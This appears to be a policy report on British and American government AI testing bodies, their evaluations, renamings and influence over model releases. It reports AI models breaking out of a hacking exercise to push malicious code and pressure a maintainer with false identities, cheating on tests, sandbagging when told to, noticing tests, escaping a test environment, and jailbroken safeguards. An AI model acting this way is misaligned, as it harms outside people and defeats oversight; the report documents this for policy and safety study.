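The institute's RepliBench tests whether a model could copy itself to other computers. Its 20 tests cover obtaining the model's weights, getting computing power, copying the model onto it and keeping the copy running. On 11 of them, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by the summer of 2025.

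A model must complete every stage to escape, so a score of 60% on separate tests does not mean that it could escape 60% of the time. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The tasks are also simpler than a real escape, and the models did much worse at the later stages than at the earlier ones. AISI judged in 2025 that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Models have since done much better on cyber ranges, which is a reason to repeat the tests before relying on that judgement.

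Testers find it harder to establish what a model would choose to do, because it might behave well only while they are watching. The institute now runs simulations in which a model could do something harmful that its task does not require. On 28 September 2026 it reported that in these simulations GPT-6 Astra tried to tamper with other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models. A developer that tested only whether the model completed its tasks could easily miss such behaviour.

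### Open-weight and Chinese models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. The time these models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore how long defenders have to prepare. The Trends Report used outside data to put the general gap at four to eight months. In July 2026, AISI made its own measurement for hacking and found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months.

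If that gap holds, people will be able to download a model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in the first half of 2027. Banks, hospitals and software companies that have no say over OpenAI's products can therefore use the British range results to get an idea of what to prepare for.

The US centre has focused more on comparing Chinese models with American ones. In September 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models against four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST reported that the American models did better overall, especially at software engineering and cyber tasks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions inserted by an outsider.

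The method is open to criticism. The jailbreak result shows how DeepSeek's models behave as supplied, which matters to a company building a product with them. It is much less informative about deliberate misuse, because anyone with the weights can easily remove the refusal training, however good it is. The centre also measured how often the models repeated what it regarded as misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party. That score depends heavily on who wrote the reference answers, unlike the result of a hacking test, in which the model either finds the flag or does not.

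The centre's broader finding that Chinese models are behind has some support from abroad. In July 2026 the British and American bodies jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. The British body also found that DeepSeek V4-Pro was behind, though only by four to seven months.

### Errors in the December range

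The institute mistakenly set up Zero Energy so that the models had more access to the company's internal systems than intended. The models had no passwords, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker who has already broken into the network. The institute disclosed the mistake, and Thesis9 reports that the next version will separately test starting from outside and inside the network.

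The mistake does not invalidate the comparison between models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, although the institute notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts. But the result does not show that either Astra model could have broken into the network from outside, because both had help at the start of the attack. This slightly weakens the institute's conclusion that its test supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models, since one criterion for that rating is the ability to carry out a new attack on a hardened target from beginning to end.

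### The July incident

The July hacking exercise that reached the real internet was a more serious failure. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff were comparing an old cyber range with a new one and ran seven models on them 122 times. In ten of those runs, models took 19 actions outside the exercise, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were careful. The models had open internet access so that they could download tools, and staff had not told them to leave outsiders alone.

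Bad test design contributed too. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. But the model also broke out of the exercise in some runs where it had everything it needed, so bad design cannot be the whole explanation. The incident may have affected the measurements as well. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so those runs were no longer independent attempts.

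The unwanted activity began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on the 28th, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute accepted that it should have reconsidered internet access sooner as models improved, and that it had no system designed to monitor tests as they ran. It also pointed out that open internet access had been common among testers and that the models had not escaped its secure environment.

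The law firm Pinsent Masons says some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That seems unlikely in the institute's case, because GitHub, the website that hosts the software project, confirmed that the agents had broken its rules, and the institute's account reflects badly on the institute.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests while it made changes. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) says that the institute had tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and had then resumed most of its testing. When it ran Zero Energy in November, the models had no internet access. That makes another incident less likely but the test less realistic, since a real attacker can go online for tools and information.

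### Too little time

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety documentation for the launch on the 17th. Four days were enough for 12 runs because a tester can do several at once. But four days leave little time to find a setup error and start again, particularly with a slower model. A typical successful run with GPT-6 Astra took almost two days.

Testing with larger computing budgets makes this problem worse, since the runs usually take longer. To save time, one of the institute's newer tools stops a test once the result is precise enough and shifts the remaining effort to where there is more doubt. The institute is also developing ways to predict from runs with small budgets how a model would do with a large one. These predictions will be most uncertain when a model behaves in a new way, which is also when officials most need a reliable answer.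 The institute simply described its results for GPT-6.2 Astra as "a floor, not a ceiling".

### Models that notice the test or cheat

A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might deliberately do badly to appear less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models could sandbag when told to. It then searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs that a model had done so without being told to, and found none. In a few cases, however, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently.

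The search could detect only what the models wrote down, and the institute acknowledged that the models might sandbag in ways its tools would miss. It has also tried to detect deception from a model's internal activity, which worked well on small models but less well on a larger one with a more complicated task. Models can also learn a great deal from the test environment. In April 2026 the institute placed an agent in a sealed-off part of its research system, and despite countermeasures the agent worked out the institute's name and who one of its operators was.

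The institute describes the evidence so far as mixed on whether Mythos 5 knew in July that it was dealing with real people. If the model thought everything was part of a game, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act in ordinary use, though the maintainer was affected either way.

Cheating can push scores the other way. On 21 July the institute reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Private testers have the same problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same setup. The model exploited faults in the test or used forbidden methods to get the answer, and its final score depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

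In a hacking test it can be hard to define cheating, because finding a way around the rules is part of the skill. Zero Energy partly avoids this problem because the institute planted no route through the network, so any route counts. For other tests, someone has to read the transcripts to check for cheating. The institute has released software to help with this, most recently Transect, which points reviewers to the parts of an agent's work that deserve a closer look.

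### The verdict on testing skill

The UK institute has shown that it can test AI systems well, most clearly in its work on safeguards. It broke through the safeguards of every system it examined, including those that developers had worked hard to protect, and developers' later fixes confirm that many of the weaknesses were real. Its tests of models' hacking abilities have been more useful for checking developers' claims than for finding abilities the developers had missed. OpenAI, for example, had given GPT-6.2 Astra its highest rating for cyber risk before the institute published the Zero Energy results.

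The skeptics were right that a test can badly understate what a model can do. Some of the best evidence comes from the institute's own work on computing budgets, which led it to change its methods. The institute was slower to recognize that the models it was testing had become dangerous to people outside the test.

The US centre's skill is harder to judge. Its joint tests with the British and its comparisons of Chinese models show that it can do serious technical work. But it has done more than 40 evaluations, and the public has seen detailed results from only a few. The best-known concern Chinese models, which it could test without early access from their developers. There is too little evidence to say whether it regularly finds problems that American developers have missed.

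## The changes of name and mandate

The two bodies changed their names three times between February 2025 and the autumn of 2026, and ministers' announcements did not reliably indicate what happened to the work. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, promised that the work would stay the same, but his department removed a subject from the institute's list that same day. Most of the testing in the United States continued, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had promised a break with the past.

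### Britain swaps "safety" for "security"

Kyle announced the change on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he argued that the change brought the institute into line with what most people would expect it to do. He said its staff were scientists who did not look into freedom of speech or decide "what counts as bias or discrimination". He also argued that businesses will only use AI if they trust it, so a better understanding of the risks should speed up its adoption. He rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and described the testing as "not a barrier to market access".

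Kyle may have had another, unstated reason. The institute tests mostly American models, so it had good cause to avoid a word that many Republicans distrusted. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* pointed out that in the same week Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI at a summit in Paris.

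Ministers gave the institute more to do. The UK government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images. Institute staff would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Kyle said in his speech that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country. He cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had just surprised the industry, as an example of how unpredictable innovation can be.

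According to the same press release, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said later in the release that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, still the institute's chair, backed him by saying that it had focused on security from the start.

Hogarth was only partly right. The remit the UK government gave the AI Safety Institute at its launch in 2023 ran from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The institute also did some work on bias, which it described in February 2024. Its researchers invented profiles of teenagers with different hobbies, personalities and academic interests, and had a language model play the teenager's friend and recommend a career. They then varied the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. When a teenager who liked French and History had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming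 a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%.

This was a good test of a plausible harm, but the institute does not seem to have followed it up. In the same post it said it would look particularly at psychological effects and what people come to believe, and over the following year it published nothing with bias in the title. The staff had therefore largely left the subject before Kyle ruled it out. The formal exclusion still matters because it makes the subject much harder to take up again.

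Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. Ten days after Munich, Kyle (2025) addressed this in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department dealt with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias, and through work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations adopt AI safely. Neither programme, as he described it, involves testing frontier models before release, which the institute was unusually well placed to do.

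### What the institute worked on afterwards

Some observers expected the institute to become much narrower. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reported that it would now be dedicated to countering AI cyber threats. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) argued that people speak of security when they fear an attacker, and of safety when something might simply fail, as in aviation. The Center thought the institute would consider only harms with a clear perpetrator, and compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane but not about whether the aeroplane is safe.

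That is a fair reading of the press release, which mentions weapons, hacking and crime but not loss of control. It does not fit Kyle's Munich speech, in which he said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He also warned Onwurah that risks might come from the models themselves.

The institute's later work is closer to the speech. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 25 posts for roughly the year before the renaming, about two a month, and 72 for the 20 months after it, about three and a half a month. Post counts are a crude measure, since some posts describe months of research and others announce a partnership. The institute was also hiring throughout, which may explain some of the rise. But at least 15 of the later posts deal with models that escape human control or act against people's intentions, compared with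 one or two of the earlier ones.

Much of this research falls into two fields, control and alignment. Control means safety measures that are meant to work even if a model deliberately tries to get around them, such as a second model that monitors its actions. A red team tests such a measure by having a stand-in for the misbehaving model try to evade it. Alignment means getting a model to act as people intend. The institute works on both partly because it expects control to become unreliable once models are too capable for human auditors to check.

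In November 2025 the institute published tests of three Claude models for misalignment, one of them still unreleased when staff examined it. In April 2026 it reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research. By July its staff were attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI systems, and in October they examined why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during the institute's test.

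Grants and job openings show the same pattern. In October 2024, under its old name, the institute offered grants of up to £200,000 for "systemic" safety. It announced 20 winners in April 2025, two months after the renaming, and kept the programme's title. By then it had also set up a second fund with the same maximum grant. In February 2026 its Alignment Project took on a first group of 60 research projects, with total funding of £27 million. Outside partners contributed some of that money, so the government spent less than the total, but an institute that was giving up on safety would be unlikely to have organised the project.

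The AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, published less than a month after Munich, advertised jobs in three teams. One worked on safeguards against misuse, and the other two, control and alignment, worked on loss of control. The institute said that after a year of building tests, it would now do and fund more research on reducing the risks it found.

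The institute has published few posts on crime by comparison, though its work with the Home Office may be less suitable for publication. The posts cover future crimes that AI may enable, child sexual abuse material and a way to measure how much AI helps with fraud. The institute also continued to research AI's effects on society, apart from bias. Staff studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how models persuade people and how much AI speeds up common office tasks. Research on misinformation, which the 2023 remit had named alongside bias, therefore continued under a different label.

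The Center for AI Policy was right to worry about failures that involve no attacker and no hidden aim, such as a model managing an electricity grid badly. Such failures are neither security threats nor cases of lost control in the usual sense. The grants for systemic safety may address some of these failures, but the institute's own published tests rarely do.

Another critic, Khlaaf, warned in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that superficial checks made in the name of security could pass frontier models as fit for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluations for such uses to be independent of industry partnerships. The institute's tests of commercial models have been far from superficial, but they provide little evidence about military systems, and its work with the Ministry of Defence is the part of its programme least visible to outsiders.

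### The American institute becomes a centre

Lutnick announced the second renaming on 3 June 2025 and presented it as relief from overregulation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes him as saying that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The charge was strange because the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. Lutnick then made national security the main ground for the new centre's tests.

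The word "safety" appears in Lutnick's announcement only as part of the old name. He gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation six duties, which the table compares with the tasks announced in 2023. The last column gives the duties that NIST listed in November 2026, under the centre's third name.

| Task | November 2023 | June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate advanced models | Yes | Yes, for risks to national security | Unchanged |
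| Help develop guidelines and standards | Yes, for safety and testing | Yes, for security | Unchanged |
| Develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Provide test environments for researchers | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Compare American and foreign systems | Not listed | Yes | Unchanged |
| Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Not listed | Yes | Unchanged |
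| Resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology | Not listed | Yes | Unchanged |

A backdoor is a hidden way to make a system misbehave on command. Looking for one is ordinary security testing, and a government that might buy foreign AI has good reason to do it. Resisting foreign regulation is harder to reconcile with a tester's job. The centre has repeatedly compared American and Chinese models since 2025, and it has a stake in the results because it also has to promote American technology abroad.

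Lutnick also told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", but testers often cannot demonstrate a new kind of risk until somebody has looked for it. His examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and did not include loss of control or alignment.

Commentators at the time disagreed about how much this mattered. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) expected more attention to the potential of commercial AI and continued checks for safety and vulnerabilities. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology policy, welcomed the focus on model evaluation and on risks from domestic and foreign models. In the group's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he took it as a sign that the administration understood that innovation and security "must go hand in hand", and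 he asked Congress to give the centre enough resources and authority. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift away from reducing long-term risks and holding developers to account, and towards putting "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". Lutnick's words support Carvao's reading, but the list of duties is closer to Carson's.

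### What the Action Plan asked for

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, gave the centre more specific duties. The centre was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, working with their developers. It was also to study whether Chinese models censored answers or repeated the Communist Party's positions, and to look for weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' AI, particularly where American infrastructure might depend on it.

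A separate instruction required NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The British decision to drop bias as a topic was similar, but the American list was longer and more openly political.

The plan also called for a research programme that would have suited the old institute. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was to lead work, with the centre's help, on making AI systems easier to understand, control and defend against attack. The administration was therefore seeking research on several of the main problems in AI safety, even though it had removed "safety" from the centre's name. NIST's recent announcements do not mention any contribution by the centre to the programme, which suggests that it has had a lower priority than testing.

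*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the plan as also telling NIST, "including CAISI", to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards and plans for responding to incidents would cover AI. Their presentation in May 2026, ten months after the plan appeared, was subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space", so the work was still at an early stage. By the autumn the centre had issued key practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train or test models. These practices bear directly on loss of control, as the British incident in July had shown.

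### What continued in Washington and what moved

Most of the American testing continued, and the published work became more varied. The institute published its two joint tests with the British under its first name. Since the renaming, the centre has published assessments of Chinese models and a post on models that cheat in tests. NIST also lists a paper on the statistics of testing language models and an agreement under which the centre supports evaluations of AI that federal agencies are considering buying.

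The clearest sign of continuity is a draft guide to human uplift studies, which the centre put out for comment under its third name. These studies stem from the worry about weapons that originally led governments to want their own testers.

The tasks that Lutnick left out are harder to trace. A different division of NIST is launching a sealed-off environment where researchers can run evaluations, so something like the old plan for test environments may have moved there. None of the centre's recent announcements is about authenticating AI-generated content.

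Other departments have led a more important task, early access to powerful models, since Trump created a process for it in June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The NSA uses a secret benchmark to judge which models count as frontier models, according to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. The centre leads only on unclassified evaluations. It remains the main office for voluntary testing, but intelligence and cybersecurity agencies now take the lead in deciding which models need the most attention.

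### "Super intelligence"

The third renaming had little to do with the centre. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies, as far as the law allowed, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and "SI", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Politico described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development", in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). The centre, which had "AI" in its name, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

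The name could mislead newcomers, because researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for systems far better than people at almost everything, while the centre still tests ordinary commercial models. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* explains that the order attached the existing legal definition of AI to the new term. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose an updated definition to Congress. If Congress adopted one, it could affect the centre's scope more than the change of name has.

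None of the centre's duties changed. In late November NIST listed the same six duties as in June 2025, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of a named laboratory. NIST had relabelled its general page on AI within a day of the order, but the page, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), still links to an "AI Risk Management Framework".

A few days later, Trump made a potentially larger change by announcing a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. Its four leaders come from intelligence, consumer protection, defence and the federal personnel office; none comes from the Commerce Department. The centre is still officially industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, but companies may now pay more attention to the force, which reports directly to the president, particularly since the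 centre's own officials have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

### Protection or restriction?

Defenders of the renamings can argue that the new names protected the testers from politicians who disliked the word "safety". Most of the evidence for this argument comes from the United States. Trump had revoked the order behind the institute, and Fortune had come close to declaring it finished four months before Lutnick's announcement. The new name allowed Lutnick to claim he had ended a Biden project while keeping the institute's place in NIST, its two agreements with developers and its main method. The number of agreements later rose to five, and the administration asked Congress for a larger budget.

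The new name may not be what saved the American institute. An administration worried about Chinese AI and hacking would have needed testers anyway, and might have kept the body under its old name or built another. The argument that a new name saved the British institute is weaker still, because no minister had threatened to close it. The change may have helped it stay on good terms with Washington, but the White House still interrupted its access in September 2026.

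The main evidence that the renamings narrowed the work is the subjects that were dropped. Britain ruled out work on bias, and the United States removed the authentication of AI-generated content from the centre's tasks and did not list loss of control. The British institute has nevertheless expanded its research on loss of control, so an institute named for security can evidently still study it. The US centre's work on cheating and incidents touches on the subject, but the centre has nothing comparable to the British alignment grants. Its small budget and its instructions probably each explain part of the difference.

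Neither body therefore abandoned its mandate, though each gave up part of it. The clearest British example is the career advice test. Government testers might still see a new model before release, but checking whether it steers poorer teenagers away from well-paid jobs is no longer part of their work.

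## Whether test results decide what is released

The mildest effect of a government test is that the developer reads a private report and launches the model as planned. The developer might instead fix a fault, delay the launch or offer the model only to selected customers. The strongest effect is a legal order that blocks the release. The table places the known cases on this scale and shows who made each decision, because a test may not be the cause of a restriction that follows it.

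| Effect on the release | Known cases | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond a private report | Probably most tests | The developer |
| Fix | OpenAI and Anthropic systems, 2025 | The developer |
| Delay | None confirmed | No one |
| Restricted release | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Restricted release | GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI, under pressure from the Trump administration |
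| Restricted release | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic, in coordination with the US government |
| Legal block | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The US Commerce Department |

The categories overlap a little, since a restricted release also delays access for everyone it excludes. Neither institute is known to have stopped a release.

### Faults that developers fixed

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that the British and American testers had found in their systems. The US centre had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software for the user. A skilled attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day of learning of them. The centre had seen the product before launch, but it found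 the flaws in the released version, so the test did not delay the release.

The British testers mainly tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They sent more than a dozen reports to OpenAI, which changed its software and trained its filters further in response. Anthropic described similar work on the filters that protect its Claude models. After government testers found a universal jailbreak that was hard to detect, Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability.

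The companies' own accounts are good evidence that the tests had some influence, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing flaw in its own product. But the companies chose which findings to describe, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the reported weaknesses they fixed.

The repairs were also fairly easy. A developer that can fix a flaw in a day has no reason to postpone a launch over it. A problem with no quick fix, such as a model that hides its failures from the people checking it, is a harder case. There is no public record of a developer holding back a model because an institute reported such a problem.

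### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text published by the White House describes a process built around a single ability, hacking:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development passes the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, and a model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
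3. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public launch may be later still. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days.

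The signed order also added the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. The order does not name the US centre, so the centre can take part only through this consultation. NIST can advise the agencies on the design of the test and the framework, but the NSA's director does not have to consult NIST or the commerce secretary before ruling on a particular model.

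A threshold based on hacking also leaves out much of what governments originally wanted the institutes to look for. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was ordinary at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. The US centre could still test it under its own agreements, but it would not have the attention of the more powerful agencies.

The NSA's double role has drawn criticism. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Iris Liu, who wrote the memo, also points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. She wants NIST to publish criteria and the Pentagon to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres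 take no money from AI developers, but many depend on the Pentagon, to which the NSA belongs, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence or required approval before release. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls this the most important clause because it rejects an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration. But the article argues that the order builds much of what a compulsory system would need, most importantly a government test that can show when a model has become dangerous. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have gone further without relying on an existing law, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress.

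Taking part also has drawbacks for developers. The Congressional Research Service warned that participating companies might face more probing questions about how they design and train their models. If so, American security officials could learn things that developers have never told the UK institute. The service added that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract hackers, and that the order came with no new money.

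### The June block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after signing the order, the administration showed that it could take a model off the market without the new process. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, it received an export-control order that cited national security and barred all foreign nationals from using either model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the ban applied both inside the United States and abroad, even to the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, as DiMolfetta's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026) also reported. Its other models stayed available.

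The Commerce Department, the centre's parent department, issued the order after officials reportedly found ways around the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). The letter to Anthropic gave no details, but the company understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the jailbroken model found a few minor software flaws that were already known. It said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

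In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's staff had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. According to Anthropic, the tests showed that the safeguards were much stronger than those of any earlier released model, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak for hacking. If the company's account is right, the department blocked the model because of one narrower jailbreak, even though the model had done unusually well in testing.

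A rule that a single jailbreak is enough to block a model's release would block nearly all models. The UK institute had broken the safeguards of every system it tested up to the end of 2025, and Anthropic doubts that any developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the evidence look weak. Officials may have had secret information that they could not put in the letter, and a method that finds minor flaws in a demonstration might find serious ones when an attacker uses it. But the department offered no such explanation, even when it lifted the controls after less than three weeks. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported on 1 July that the controls had been lifted.

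Zafar also mentions that the restrictions came after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that the company still did not know why it had been restricted. That dispute may have made officials more willing to act against Anthropic, but the order of events does not prove this.

The US centre's role is unknown. It was the obvious body to represent the government in the pre-launch tests, and its staff may also have seen the jailbreak, but neither Anthropic nor the centre's parent department has publicly named it as the source of the evidence. The decision to block the models belonged to the department, which can use export law in ways that NIST cannot.

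### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed leaked reports that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis company RANE, attributes the restriction to pressure from the Trump administration. OpenAI said the limited release was the best way to work with the government towards wider access, but that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

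No one issued a legal order this time, so the decision was formally OpenAI's. But OpenAI can hardly have decided freely while Anthropic's two newest models were still switched off. Neither OpenAI nor the administration cited a particular test result as the reason, and there is no public sign that a finding by the US centre led to the restriction.

Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* says that the government used the voluntary system in Trump's order to shape the release of two of the most powerful models within weeks. The timing does not quite fit, because the order gave agencies until 1 August to design that system and both interventions came in June. Officials blocked Fable 5 with export law and restricted GPT-5.6 through informal pressure, so neither case shows how the voluntary system works.

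Axios' *AI+ Government* had already described the administration's approach as a "shadow AI policy" of deciding company by company, without clear rules. That makes it hard for a developer to plan, because a good test result may not help if officials decide each case separately. A company that knows the threshold can test its own model, improve the safeguards and estimate when it can launch.

RANE warned instead that restrictions on the release and export of American models would slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. The UK institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by only a few months, which gives this some support. Keeping an American model from the public for a few weeks gives defenders a little extra time, but a much longer restriction would be less useful once people could download a similar model.

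In July, CNBC's two sources said the administration was now choosing which customers got early access to models, and The Next Web reported that it was doing so through a programme called Gold Eagle. Until then, Anthropic had decided for itself which organisations could use Mythos, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak.

The White House replied that participation was voluntary. Both accounts could be partly true, since a developer may be free to stay out of the programme but need approval for each partner once it has joined. The June order lets the government help choose partners, though it describes this as working together and does not give officials a veto. After the block on Fable 5, a company also had good reason to worry about what might happen if it refused.

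The centre has no visible part in choosing partners. Its job is to find out what a model can do. Its tests might help decide which bank or power company should have the model first, but they could not settle the matter, because that decision depends on who most needs protection and who can be trusted.

### The August framework and the September pact

The administration finished its voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that it included tests of the most advanced American models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). Officials invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the tests the next day. Sam Altman had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests and OpenAI's coming models.

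The announcement came just after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Trump had ordered the framework almost two months earlier, though the timing made it look like a response to these incidents.

The most important details for a developer are still secret. The official did not say what the tests measure or how the government will report the results. The White House also would not disclose when companies would start using the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). In *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, Tucker (2026) expected that the framework could influence how companies develop advanced AI, even though much of it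 was confidential.

The order implies the framework's outline: a ruling by the NSA, up to 30 days of government access and a jointly chosen list of partners. It is unclear what happens if a model passes the threshold and the government still has concerns on the thirtieth day. The order allows the developer to go ahead, but doing so without first talking to the White House would be risky.

In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question mattered directly to Britain, because the White House had just kept new models from British testers for at least 17 days.

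The order entitled NIST, the US centre's parent agency, to be consulted, but no public document shows what NIST advised or whether the lead agencies accepted the advice. The centre was poorly placed to argue its case because its director had resigned less than two weeks before the deadline.

In late September, Trump announced a safety pact with AI companies, which was also voluntary. A developer that broke it would risk angering the president, a serious threat after June. But the pact does not give the centre or anyone else the legal power to refuse a release.

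### Whether the gatekeeper is somewhere else

Critics on the right and left have concluded that the United States now in effect has a licensing system. An essay from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the supposedly voluntary order had created a mandatory system of approval before release, and cited Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, made much the same argument about the August framework, calling it voluntary "in name only".

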